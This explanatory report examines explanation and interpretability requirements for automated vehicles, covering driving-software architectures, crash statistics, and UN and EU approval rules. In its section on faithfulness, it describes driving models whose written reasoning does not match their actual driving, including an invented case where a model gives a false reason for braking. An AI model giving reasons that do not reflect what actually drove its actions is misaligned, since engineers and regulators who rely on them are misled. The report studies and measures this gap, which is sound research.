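# Interpretability and explanation requirements for AI in safety-critical transport

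## What it means to explain an automated vehicle

To explain an automated vehicle, meaning one driven by software, is to give somebody an account of why it drove as it did. This became difficult fairly recently. Engineers used to write a control system's rules by hand and could look up the rule behind any action. They now train much of the driving software on examples, which produces a very large set of numbers with no rules to look up. These vehicles now drive on public roads, and Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had passed 200 million driverless miles by August 2026, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026).

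In an invented example, a driverless taxi with one passenger is doing 40 km/h along a straight street on a dry afternoon. It brakes hard, stops for nine seconds on what looks like a clear road, and moves off again. A van behind brakes too late and dents its bumper. An empty plastic bag had blown across the lane just before the stop, but the passenger was looking at her phone and did not see it.

People who ask why an automated taxi stopped need different answers. The passenger mostly wants to know whether to stay in the car. An engineer at the company wants to know which piece of software to change. The authority that approved the vehicle wants to know whether this will happen again, and in how many other taxis. The crash investigator wants the sequence of events: what the sensors picked up, how the software interpreted it, when the brakes came on, and whether the stop helped cause the collision.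 The International Transport Forum's *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025) warns that where the law blames the driver behind for a rear-end crash, unexpected braking by automated vehicles can stay hidden as a cause. "It stopped for a plastic bag" would satisfy the passenger but would not answer most of what the other three need to know.

### Who is driving, and where

The usual vocabulary for automated vehicles comes from SAE International's standard J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). It sorts driving automation into six levels according to how the human driver and the system divide the driving.

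| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Taking over when something fails | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | – |
| 1 | Driver and system (one of the two each) | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | A person who must be ready to respond | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
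| 5 | System | System | System | Any road a human driver could manage |

At Level 3 and above, the hardware and software together are called an automated driving system (ADS) because they perform the whole driving task. The taxi is at Level 4, so its passenger takes no part in the driving, and an explanation can only make them feel better or worse. If the same stop had happened at Level 2, the driver would have been supervising and would have had a second or so to decide whether to override it.

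The levels describe a division of roles that the manufacturer sets, and SAE International notes that nobody can determine a level by observation alone. A level also applies to whichever feature is running, so the same car can operate at Level 1 at one time and Level 3 at another. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) studied how drivers, manufacturers and policymakers use J3016 in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*. They found that it is still the prevalent scheme but is poorly matched to what those groups understand and need.

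The "limited" in the table refers to the operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the system is designed to work. SAE International's examples include a vehicle confined to a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. An authority would ask early on whether the taxi was inside its ODD when it stopped. Answering can take some work, and a claim that the car had left its ODD has to be supported from the record. In another of the standard's examples, a Level 3 motorway feature that requires clear lane markings reaches a short stretch where they have faded. It keeps driving for a while using its map and the vehicle in front, and prompts the human to take over only when the markings disappear for longer.

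J3016 includes an example similar to the invented case. A Level 4 vehicle stops for an object that appears too large to drive over. The explanation has to come from a person in a remote office, who sees through the vehicle's cameras that the object is an empty bag and tells the vehicle to proceed.

### From camera to brake

*Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues, 2024) describes an automated vehicle's processing layer by layer. Localisation places the vehicle on a digital map. Perception finds and labels what is around it, and prediction estimates where moving things will go next. The planner then chooses a path and speed, and control turns that choice into steering, throttle and braking. Two further layers handle communication with people and supervision of the whole system, including its data logs. AI dominates localisation, perception and planning,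 and matters somewhat less in control. An investigator can therefore usually establish without much trouble that the brakes came on because the planner required a stop, but explaining why the planner required it is harder.

How hard this is depends on how the developers built that chain. In a modular system, each stage passes the next a list of labelled objects that a person can read. For the taxi, the log might show a pedestrian at 18 metres with 62 per cent confidence, then a predicted path that puts the pedestrian in the lane within two seconds, then a planned stop. An engineer can see that stopping was a sensible response to the label and that the label was wrong. If that list is the planner's only input, it contains all the information available to the planner. The log does not show why the perception stage mistook a bag for a person, since that stage is normally a neural network.

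Developers have been moving away from this design for reasons that have little to do with explanation. In their survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) write that the design's hand-built interfaces break down in rare situations and that an error in perception spreads through every later stage. An end-to-end network avoids these interfaces by mapping sensor data directly to a path or to control commands. In the purest version, the investigator of the taxi's stop has the camera frames, the braking command, and layers of unlabelled numbers in between. She can replay the scene with the bag erased to see whether the car still stops, but she has no intermediate list to read.

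*Continuous Actions from Discrete Minds* (2026) claims that without language, end-to-end networks offer "no principled mechanism for inspecting their internal reasoning". This slightly overstates the problem, since altering a scene and replaying it is a principled test, and many end-to-end networks also learn to output detected objects or maps. Waymo's research model EMMA, for example, turns camera data into planned paths, objects and elements of the road layout, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. However, a network can produce a correct list of objects alongside a path that does not depend on the list.

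A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes in camera images and text and produces driving actions, often with written reasoning. Hu and colleagues express this as a = H(F(x)), where x is the input, F is a large model trained on images and text, and H is a component that turns F's internal state into an action. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes how one VLA, Nvidia's Alpamayo, works. The model receives images from several cameras, the car's recent motion and a text prompt. It first writes a "chain of causation", a short text linking a driving decision to its causes. A separate network, the action expert, then starts from random noise and refines it step by step into accelerations and curvatures, from which the software computes a path.

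The action expert receives the language model's stored internal state, which covers the images and the recent motion as well as the written sentence. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, describe the general arrangement as two draws. The model first draws its reasoning c from p(c | x), where x is the scene, and then draws its path a from p(a | c, x). Because the second draw also depends on x, the path can follow from the scene with the sentence making little or no difference. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether a VLA's reasoning trace, the written reasons it produces along with its action, tells a reader anything about the driving.

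Some VLAs use what Hu and colleagues call a dual-system design, in which the language model passes guidance to a separate planner that can enforce physical limits and safety constraints. If the guidance is plain text and the planner receives little else, people can inspect that text much as they would a modular system's object list. This advantage is lost when the guidance is a vector of learned numbers.

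Good driving also doesn't require written reasons. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) presents a camera-only end-to-end policy with 68 million parameters, trained in under a day on a single eight-GPU machine. In the AlpaSim simulator, it scored higher than Alpamayo 1 and 1.5, which do write out their reasons. Simulator results may not hold on real roads, but a developer who looks only at driving scores has no obvious reason to choose a model that writes out its reasons.

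Commercial systems mix these designs, so company labels are a poor guide to what an inspector will find. Tesla replaced its older code with an end-to-end architecture. Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, told Axios that relying on a single end-to-end system introduces risks, though Waymo has a commercial interest in the alternative. Yet Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes components that exchange learned numerical representations and train together end to end, while also producing readable objects, attributes and road elements. *ML at Waymo* (2026), a slide deck by Tsui, the head of Waymo's machine-learning platform, also describes a vision-language model whose outputs include written rationales. In such a hybrid, the object list may be accurate but omit some of what the planner received. Someone writing an explanation requirement would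 do better to ask what passes between the stages, and how much of it a person can read, than whether the system is "end-to-end".

### Transparency, interpretability, explanation, faithfulness

People use these words interchangeably, and requirements go wrong as a result.

Transparency is how much of a system, its training data, its test results and its logs a given outsider can access. KE:SAI complains that Nvidia released Alpamayo 1's weights (the numbers that training produced) and the code to run them, but not the 80,000 hours of driving data or the training recipe. Even full release would not make the model understandable, because nobody can tell how it works by reading its weights.

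Interpretability is a property of the model itself. The International Transport Forum takes its definition from a German specification, under which a system is interpretable if its elements or features "can be assigned meanings". This is a weak requirement, because the taxi's label "pedestrian" has a clear meaning even though it is unclear how the network produced it. In what follows, an interpretable model is one built so that a person can follow how its inputs lead to its output, such as a short list of braking rules or a small decision tree.

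The alternative is to leave the model as it is and use a separate method after training to produce a post-hoc explanation of its output. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving*, a review by Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues (2024), distinguishes interpretable design from several other approaches, including surrogate models, which are simpler models used to explain a complicated one. A person who reads an interpretable model is reading the model that drives the vehicle, whereas a surrogate can match the driving model on a thousand ordinary scenes and differ from it on the scene with the bag. A VLA's reasoning trace doesn't fit neatly into either category, because the driving model writes it while driving, but the vehicle's path need not depend on it.

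An explanation is an answer to someone's "why". The international standard ISO/IEC 22989, which the International Transport Forum also quotes, defines explainability as a system's capacity to express the important factors behind its results in a way that humans can understand. Under this definition, an explanation must report the factors that actually influenced the result, and a human must be able to understand them. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation meets the first requirement. An explanation can meet either requirement without meeting the other.

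### Clear and false, faithful and useless

Suppose the taxi runs on a VLA that learned to brake at that spot because human drivers in its training data often did. It would have stopped with or without the bag, but its trace reads "Stop for the pedestrian entering the lane". This clear but false explanation satisfies the passenger and leads the engineer to spend a month improving pedestrian detection, after which the taxi still stops at the same spot.

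Real models show gaps of this kind. Manalu and colleagues took scenes in which a model's stated reasoning called for a move left or right, and checked which side its planned path ended on. Alpamayo-1.5's path ended on the stated side in 71 of 155 scenes, slightly under half. AutoVLA, another driving VLA, matched in 187 of 202 scenes from a different dataset. The measure is crude, since a car that edges around a parked truck and returns to its lane finishes about where it started. This probably does not explain the whole difference between the models, because AutoVLA still matched in 66 of 74 scenes on the dataset used for Alpamayo, though these were not necessarily the same scenes or manoeuvres. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), the paper that introduced the Alpamayo line, describes a stage of reinforcement learning (training by reward) intended to keep the reasoning consistent with the driving. Alpamayo-1.5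 went through training of that type and still showed the gap.

The opposite failure, an explanation that is faithful but unintelligible, is easier to produce. A printout of every weight in the taxi's network and every multiplication between the camera frame and the braking command would be a completely faithful account of the stop, but it would be no use to the passenger and hardly more to the engineer. Kuznietsov and colleagues attribute the opacity of neural networks to their sheer size and level of abstraction.

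Short explanations can fail in the same way if they reach the wrong reader. The log entry "pedestrian, 62 per cent, 18 metres" is what the engineer needs, but a passenger who reads it learns that her taxi stopped for a person who was not there, and she may reasonably decide to leave the vehicle.

The approval authority has a different problem, because even a faithful and readable account of one stop shows little about how often such stops occur. Its decision may rest on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The taxi company might argue that needless stops are rare within its ODD and seldom endanger the traffic behind, and support this with test results and road data. An explanation of the bag incident could be part of that evidence, provided somebody had first checked that it was true.

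## Deciding whether an explanation is needed

An authority could approve a driverless taxi based only on how its crashes per million miles compare with those of human drivers, without requiring an explanation of its driving. Official guidance on AI usually calls for more than this, and much of the European guidance derives from one list.

### How transparency became part of trustworthiness

In 2018 the European Commission set up the High-Level Expert Group on AI to advise on its AI strategy. After an open consultation that drew more than 500 comments, the group published *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The guidelines describe trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and set seven requirements: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being;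 and accountability.

Fernández Llorca and Gómez (2021), of the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, applied the list to automated vehicles in *Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles*. They caution that "trustworthy" here is the name of a framework of principles and criteria and is not meant literally. Transparency is therefore part of trustworthiness by definition, so the experts did not need to show that people trust transparent systems more or that such systems crash less.

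Transparency in this framework covers traceability (records of the data and the process), explainability, and telling people that they are dealing with an AI system and what its limits are. *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2021), which applied the group's checklist to a driver-assistance system, quotes a demand for openness about "data, system and AI business models". A company could meet much of that demand without explaining a single braking event. The checklist has two criteria for explainability, and neither mentions engineers or crash investigators. The first is whether the company explains decisions to users, and the second is whether it keeps surveying users to see if they understand.

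The guidelines call for explanations only as far as possible. Where a model is a black box, they allow other measures instead, such as traceability, audits and open communication about what the system can do.

The experts wrote this for AI in general. Kuznietsov and colleagues looked for published requirements specific to AI in driving, found none, and used the European list and a similar American one instead.

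Fernández Llorca and Gómez found the seven requirements at very different stages of maturity and called for new methods or rules under all of them. Safety testing had come furthest. They reported important steps in simulation, proving-ground tests and road tests, though the tests still lacked realistic behaviour by other road users. Research on interfaces for people inside the car was well established, but research on communicating with pedestrians was much less so. Tracing a vehicle's learned components was still an open research question. Fernández Llorca and Gómez nevertheless favoured making explainability a condition of type approval, the official clearance of a vehicle model before sale, while noting that this would need new test procedures, methods and metrics. An authority that followed this advice in 2021 would therefore have had no agreed way to check whether a vehicle met the requirement.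 Fernández Llorca et al. (2025), drawing on a workshop with 21 academics, still place some of these problems at an early stage.

### Four reasons to ask

Trustworthiness is too broad a goal for an authority to use in deciding which explanation to demand. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) examined why people want interpretable models and found their motives "diverse and occasionally discordant". For vehicles, people have at least four motives, which justify quite different documents.

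An engineer needs to know why the taxi stopped for the bag so that other taxis don't do the same. This argument assumes that the cause will recur, that engineers can find it faster with an explanation than by trial and error, and that the explanation is true. The International Transport Forum recommends designing AI systems to explain how specific inputs lead to specific decisions, which it says "ensures that identified risks do not resurface". That claim is too strong, since somebody still has to fix the fault and test the fix. Fault-finding justifies a technical account of failures and near misses, faithful enough to act on, for people who can change the software. The account can arrive days later, and the company doesn't need one for stops that went well.

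Human supervision requires much quicker explanations. They are needed when a person has the authority and time to intervene but cannot tell from the road alone that the system is about to err. Fernández Llorca and Gómez place the driver "in the loop" at Levels 1 and 2, "on the loop" at Level 3 and out of it at Levels 4 and 5. The taxi's passenger therefore lacks the authority to intervene. A remote operator may meet all three conditions. She can see the bag on camera, but not that the software has labelled it a pedestrian. She needs a plain display of what the system has detected and whether it is near its limits. An account of how the network learned to brake would only slow her down. Experiments are needed to test whether such displays improve interventions.

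If the van driver claims compensation for his bumper, an explanation matters to him if the claim depends on what caused the stop, he cannot establish the cause another way, and he can obtain the evidence. Fernández Llorca and Gómez expect victims and insurers to need the same expertise as a professional auditor, at great cost, and point out that shifting the burden of proof to the manufacturer would help them. The van driver could then win without any explanation, and the manufacturer would have a strong reason to produce one. The strength of this argument for explanation therefore depends on liability law. It also depends on the level of automation, because Fernández Llorca and Gómez assign the driver full responsibility at Levels 1 and 2, a shared and contestable part at Level 3, and none at Levels 4 and 5. Where the argument holds, it justifies a preserved, time-stamped record that the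 other side's expert can check, not just a narrative that the company writes afterwards.

Finally, the people whom the vehicle puts at risk may have a claim to an explanation. The Joint Research Centre's *Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) notes that these vehicles endanger strangers "without prior consent". The argument is that whoever imposes a risk on people owes them reasons they can understand and dispute. Crash statistics cannot refute this argument, because it does not depend on explanations making vehicles safer. Its weakness is that human drivers also endanger strangers, but owe them only compliance with public rules, not a commentary on their driving. The argument therefore supports a public justification of how the vehicle drives in general, including how much risk it creates and for whom. It also supports telling injured people what happened to them, but it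 does not obviously support a screen that explains every lane change.

### The case for doing without

The main evidence against requiring explanations comes from Waymo. By the end of June 2026, its vehicles had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company compares their crashes with those average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The published rates are roughly as follows.

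| Crash outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |

Waymo did this analysis itself, but it used crash reports that operators must file with the federal regulator, and it lists the report numbers so that others can repeat the calculation. Chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference in the top row. Observing three serious crashes is statistically compatible with a true average of about 0.6 to 8.8, and the human figure is 58. The analysis could establish this difference without explaining any braking decisions.

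An authority can also do harm by delaying or rejecting a safer vehicle because its software is opaque, since people die in crashes that the vehicle would have avoided. The Joint Research Centre observes that even small safety gains over human drivers save lives, and that inflated expectations can hold those gains back.

Philosophers of medicine have already debated whether to prefer interpretable systems over more accurate ones. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, by Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, defends interpretable systems against the charge that this preference may be a "lethal prejudice". Supporters of the charge note that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and that lithium's effect on mood remains poorly understood. Surgeons, meanwhile, did a lot of harm by performing radical mastectomies based on a clear theory about cancer recurrence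 that trials later showed to be false. Those who make this argument assume that making a system interpretable reduces its accuracy, which some researchers, notably Cynthia Rudin, dispute.

The reasoning of doctors and drivers, like that of many AI systems, is hard to inspect. A driving examiner therefore decides whether to issue a licence by watching the learner drive.

Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, questions the demand for interpretability. She argues that the concept is imprecise, and that people want interpretability only as a means to other ends. An authority can deal with the imprecision by specifying who the explanation is for, what question it must answer and how its faithfulness will be tested. The second point is harder to answer, because the authority must then ask what else would achieve those ends. A change in the burden of proof might help the van driver more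 than any explanation. Her second point has less force where the company owes people reasons, because giving reasons is then an end in itself.

A related question is whether to regulate how a vehicle is built or only how it behaves. Governments have argued over this in GRVA, the working party on automated vehicles of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which develops international vehicle regulations. According to GRVA's *Artificial intelligence definition and specifics of its application for automated road vehicles* (2021), Russia proposed treating AI as software, and therefore as a design feature for which the group should not write requirements. The Russian expert also held that verifying an AI system's performance was impossible, and suggested leaving risk reduction to an audit. These positions are hard to reconcile, because regulators can usually leave design alone only when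 they can test behaviour instead. If they can't, they have to rely entirely on the audit, and auditors will want to know how the system works. The expert from CLEPA, the European suppliers' association, rejected the word "impossible" and pointed to black-box testing and statistical methods, which is a better argument for leaving design alone.

In GRVA's *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), France called transparency the basis for trust, while the United States questioned the need to regulate AI at all. The FIA, which represents motoring organisations, asked for transparency for the sake of consumers and later at type approval, according to GRVA's *Artificial Intelligence*. But France's stated concern was being able to check that the systems function properly, which an authority with access to the vehicle and its test results could do without an explanation of any decision.

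### Rare events

If a fleet drives *m* miles without a particular kind of event, its owner can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*m*. For 271 million miles, that limit is about one event per 90 million miles, so a rarer kind of failure could easily be present and not yet have occurred. In 2021 Fernández Llorca and Gómez repeated the common view that test driving alone could not prove safety for either injuries or deaths. Waymo's mileage has since settled the question for injuries in the places where it drives, but only after the company put the vehicles into service. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts still consider the data limited because catastrophic crashes are rare.

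Averages can also hide important differences between types of crash. Waymo's injury crashes at intersections are 96 per cent below the human benchmark, but its front-to-rear injury crashes, which make up nearly half of its total, are only 48 per cent below (88 crashes against the benchmark's 169). Since Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, many of these may be inattentive humans hitting a car that stopped for good reason. In others, the car may have stopped unnecessarily, as it did for the plastic bag. Telling these cases apart requires establishing why each car braked, which the totals don't show.

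The comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo vehicle, because police data on human drivers leave out untouched vehicles too. If the taxi braked for the bag and the van swerved into a cyclist, Waymo's total would not include the cyclist's injury.

Testing behaviour only partly fills the gap. The International Transport Forum warns that scenario tests work less well for rare cases, where data are scarce, and that manufacturers may tune their vehicles to known scenarios. The comparison with human drivers is even weaker. A driving examiner doesn't test whether learners can recognise a plastic bag because she already knows that people can, but she has no such knowledge about a neural network. Every taxi running the same software also shares its mistakes, unlike individual learners. Krishnan's question about other means has the fewest good answers in rare cases, since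 a single event can't be analysed statistically.

### Software updates

Unlike aspirin, which is the same molecule it was a century ago, driving software changes. Waymo's 271 million miles combine every version that carried passengers, so a crash rate from years of driving provides little evidence about the safety of a version installed last week.

A large fleet can quickly drive enough miles to test a new version, though. The human benchmark for serious-injury crashes is 0.21 per million miles, so about 14 million miles without one would show that the new version does better. Waymo's total grew by about 50 million miles between March and June 2026, and at that rate it would drive 14 million in under a month. A company with fifty cars might need years. Even Waymo would be slow to notice an update that tripled its own serious-crash rate, because the new rate would still be only about one per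 30 million miles.

Behavioural testing works well for software updates, because an authority can run the same tests on the old and new versions. Industry seems content with this approach. At GRVA, the carmakers' association OICA accepted that new versions of AI software relevant to type approval need approval before deployment, and the International Telecommunication Union wanted such software frozen and tested first. An explanation adds less, mainly a better idea of which tests to repeat. Testing works less well when software keeps learning in each car, a problem that CLEPA raised. Each car then becomes a slightly different system, so neither the fleet's record nor a test of one car establishes how another will behave.

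### New operating areas

Waymo's fleet had no serious-injury crashes in 8.6 million miles of driving in Atlanta, which is reported as 100 per cent below the human benchmark. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 such crashes over that distance, so a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would still have none roughly 15 per cent of the time. Crashes with any injury are more informative, because Waymo had about 7 and human drivers would have had about 56. Outcome data for a new city therefore become useful fairly soon for common harms but much later for severe ones.

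Results from one kind of road may not transfer at all to another. Waymo's benchmarks exclude freeways, and analysts cited by Quartz note that its vehicles keep to urban roads the company has already mapped. Human licences do transfer, because long experience shows how people adapt, and someone who learned to drive in Phoenix can usually cope with Atlanta. The International Transport Forum says that AI systems make decisions in a fundamentally different way from humans.

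In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote reaches a similar view about medical AI. He argues that opacity is a problem insofar as it undermines efforts to ensure that a model generalises or to make good decisions jointly with a clinician. For a vehicle entering a new city, the useful explanation shows what the driving depends on. If it shows that the planner relies heavily on painted lane markings, the authority knows to test the planner on streets where the markings have worn away.

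### When crash data are enough

An authority deciding whether a vehicle may keep operating can rely on outcome data alone if all of these conditions hold:

- **Enough miles.** The upper 95 per cent confidence limit on the rate of the harm in question is below the rate that the authority will tolerate. With no events at all, a tolerated rate of *r* per mile takes about 3/*r* miles.
- **The same software.** The current version drove those miles, or has passed tests that compare it with the version that did.
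- **The same conditions.** The miles cover the roads, weather and speeds for which the company wants permission.
- **A complete count.** The data include harm to people whom the vehicle never touched.
- **No human backup.** Safety does not depend on a person noticing that the system is going wrong.

If the system has driven too few miles or the roads are new to it, the authority should ask what its decisions depend on and use the answer to choose further tests. A company with no driverless miles starts in this position. If it cannot give a faithful answer, the authority can restrict it to a small area until it has driven enough miles. If the software has changed, it should be retested first. If the incident count is incomplete, the company should explain the individual incidents that are missing from the totals or cannot be classified, such as needless stops. If a person has to step in, the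 explanation requirement should cover what that person sees while the vehicle is moving.

The rule covers permission to operate. The duty to account for a particular crash remains, because a 95 per cent reduction does not explain why a taxi hit and injured a cyclist.

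## Finding what road-vehicle law requires

An authority needs legal power to demand an explanation from a taxi company. Road-vehicle law provides less of this power than the European guidance on trustworthy AI might suggest. Most of the rules require companies to document how they designed and tested their systems and to provide evidence that the systems drive safely. They require very little explanation of individual decisions, such as why a vehicle braked at a particular moment.

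It helps to sort what a text requires into four kinds of duty:

- explaining a decision, such as telling the van driver why the taxi stopped for nine seconds
- documenting the design, such as giving the authority a diagram of the software
- informing users, such as telling a remote operator when the system will call for help
- showing safe behaviour, such as handing over test results and crash rates

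Lawmakers use the word "explain" for all four, so a reader has to check what the company must explain and to whom. Some of the best-known texts are not legally binding, have not yet taken effect, or do not apply to vehicles.

### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), the parent body of GRVA, adopted the first worldwide rules for automated driving systems. UN News (2026) reported that the rules set common safety requirements and a shared method of validation. They come in two versions, which have largely the same technical content but differ in legal effect, as a law-firm briefing explains (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members include the EU, Japan and South Korea. The regulation binds the countries that apply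 it, and they recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 is a template for national rules and falls under a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, China and Canada.

After the June vote, Regulation No. 185 must still pass a six-month objection period before it can enter into force. That period began on 30 July 2026, when the United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft. Unless more than one-fifth of them object, the Regulation will count as adopted and enter into force on the same day, probably 30 January 2027. A company that claims in December 2026 that its taxi has approval under the Regulation is therefore mistaken. GTR No. 26 has no such date, because each country decides how to adopt it.

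Both texts require three things of the manufacturer. It must have a safety management system, meaning the organisation and procedures it uses to find and deal with hazards over the life of the vehicle. It must present a safety case. After launch, it must monitor its vehicles and report significant safety events. Japan's representative told WP.29 that the drafts rely more on these requirements than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to *ADS* (2026), an entry on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks and summarises UN vehicle documents. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), from another law firm, Sidley, also notes that the GTR does not set a single "bright-line performance metric".

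In the taxi's case, the auditor of the safety management system would check that someone at the company receives reports of needless braking and decides whether they reveal a hazard. The safety case would have to address needless braking if it is a foreseeable danger to the traffic behind. Under the monitoring requirements, the company would report the collision with the van if it met the reporting threshold. The company could do all this properly without finding out why the network mistook the bag for a pedestrian.

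The official outline of the draft does not include a duty to explain individual decisions. In its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the US vehicle regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), lists the draft's contents as performance of the driving task, safe interaction with users, duties of the manufacturer, the test environment, the safety case, and monitoring after deployment. But a company may still need to give an explanation as part of its safety case. If it argues that it has found and removed the cause of its needless stops, the authority can ask how it knows. The company can use counts to support the weaker claim that such stops are rare.

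The standard the company must meet is also open to argument. Both texts require the system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. A proposed amendment to the guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would have manufacturers explain how they determine and apply this concept. They could choose one approach or combine several, and none would be presumed better. One company might compare its crash rate with that of human drivers, and another might model how soon an attentive driver would brake. An authority would need this explanation to judge the results, but it would not learn anything about the software from it.

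The guidance is still a draft. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) lists it for consideration by WP.29 in November 2026 and possible adoption in March 2027. The May version covered how to describe an ODD, how to structure a safety case, how to judge whether a simulation is credible, and which occurrences to report. The published summary of that version does not mention AI, though the full text might. Even if it does, the guidance could not create a duty to explain, because it may only interpret the regulations and may not add obligations.

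Monitoring also mostly concerns outcomes. In October 2026, the European Commission presented work on safety performance indicators, measures such as the distance to the vehicle ahead that can reveal danger before a crash. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the Commission used a dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes to test how well different indicators separate crashes from normal driving. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, headway scored 0.883 and time to collision 0.832. Such an indicator could show that vans keep coming too close to the taxis, but someone would still have to work out whether the taxis brake for no reason or the van drivers follow too closely.

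According to a British paper from September 2026, some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no matching assessment provision, and some assessment provisions match no requirement. An authority could therefore have no agreed way to check whether a vehicle meets a requirement. Mutual recognition creates another weakness. Switzerland asked whether the rules on an approval authority's competence also bind authorities that receive an approval from abroad, and the United Kingdom answered that they bind only the authority that grants it. The country where a vehicle drives may thus rely on a safety case that its own experts never assessed.

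### What UN bodies have written about AI

WP.29 has a separate document on AI, WP.29/1182, which began as a draft resolution with guidance. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, its main recommendations are that manufacturers validate AI systems before deployment, respect data-protection law, and consider safety, security, the environment and society. AI-related software updates should also not significantly change a certified function unless the manufacturer returns for certification. None of these recommendations covers explanations. The one on updates is the most useful to an authority, because a change to the taxi's network could invalidate both its test results and any earlier account of how it works.

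Approval authorities have found this insufficient. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the proposal to create a working group on AI stated that manufacturers were already presenting vehicles in which AI performs safety-critical functions, and that authorities and the technical services that test for them "lack a frame of reference" for auditing how companies develop it. WP.29's earlier guidelines on automated driving had considered AI in development and virtual testing, as a representative of the American carmakers' council pointed out in a discussion reported by GlobalAutoRegs, but that falls far short of specifying what auditors should look for.

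WP.29 set up the group in March 2025 after the United Kingdom and Germany proposed it. Its tasks are to review the literature, write guidance on good practice, report back, and then consider whether more is needed. GlobalAutoRegs describes an early draft that catalogued 23 risks and matched each with standards that might help to manage it. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the consolidated draft of May 2026 includes "blackbox behaviour" among the risks of models and their training. Both that draft and the June version, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Reference Document for the use of Artificial Intelligence*, also list insufficient documentation among the risks that affect a system as a whole.

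The group lists opacity as a risk, so a manufacturer can treat it like any other risk. The manufacturer could make the model easier to understand, but it could also add an independent safety monitor, test more widely or narrow the ODD. The draft describes its risk-management practices as illustrative. Someone writing an explanation requirement could use the catalogue as a checklist and require the manufacturer to state which remedy it chose for opacity and why.

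One proposed addition comes closer to requiring explanations. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it defines human oversight as people's ability to monitor, understand, intervene in and override AI outputs that affect safety. Because the definition includes understanding, a supervisor who can press a stop button but cannot tell when to press it would not satisfy it. But under the proposal, oversight also varies with the level of automation, so the definition might require very little for a Level 4 taxi, where no human supervises the driving from moment to moment.

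### European type approval

In the EU, an authority dealing with the taxi today would start with the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). It covers the type approval of automated driving systems for automated valet parking and for fully automated vehicles, such as the driverless taxi, that carry people or goods within a predefined area or along a predefined route. A separate UN regulation on automated lane keeping covers cars that drive themselves only until they hand control back to a driver.

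The legal test concerns unreasonable risk, which the Regulation defines as a higher risk to occupants and other road users than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations within the ODD. Its definition of operational safety includes hazards from "false/missed detection" when the system has no fault. Mistaking a bag for a pedestrian is a false detection, so the manufacturer cannot dismiss the stop by showing that every component worked as designed.

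Because automated driving systems are complex, the recitals state, performance requirements and tests need to be supplemented by documentation in which the manufacturer shows that the system is free of unreasonable risk. Annex I lists what an applicant has to supply. It includes the following:

- the functional architecture, with the sensors, maps and control units
- an outline of the software architecture, for example as a block diagram
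- the "means by which the realization of ADS logic is determined"
- a general explanation of the main design provisions for safe operation under faults, disturbances and conditions outside the ODD
- the conditions under which the system calls on an on-board or remote operator
- how the system interacts with occupants and operators
- how the manufacturer chose its test scenarios and validated the system

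These are design documents and evidence of safe behaviour. The general explanation covers provisions that engineers built in deliberately, such as pulling over when a sensor fails. For a modular system, an assessor could learn a lot from the block diagram and the account of the "logic" about how detecting an object leads to braking. An end-to-end network could appear on the same diagram as one box between the cameras and the controls, and its "logic" would be what it learned in training. A company could accurately describe its training data and validation in that entry, and the assessor would still be unable to say why the taxi stops for bags. Fernández Llorca et al. count opacity and unpredictability among the characteristics that distinguish AI from traditional vehicle systems, and the application form deals with opacity mainly by requiring documents about things other than the model itself.

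An assessor can still use the entry on system logic to ask what passes between the stages of the software, and the entry on scenarios to request tests with harmless objects in the road. How fully the company must answer depends on the technical specifications in Annex II and the assessment procedures in Annex III.

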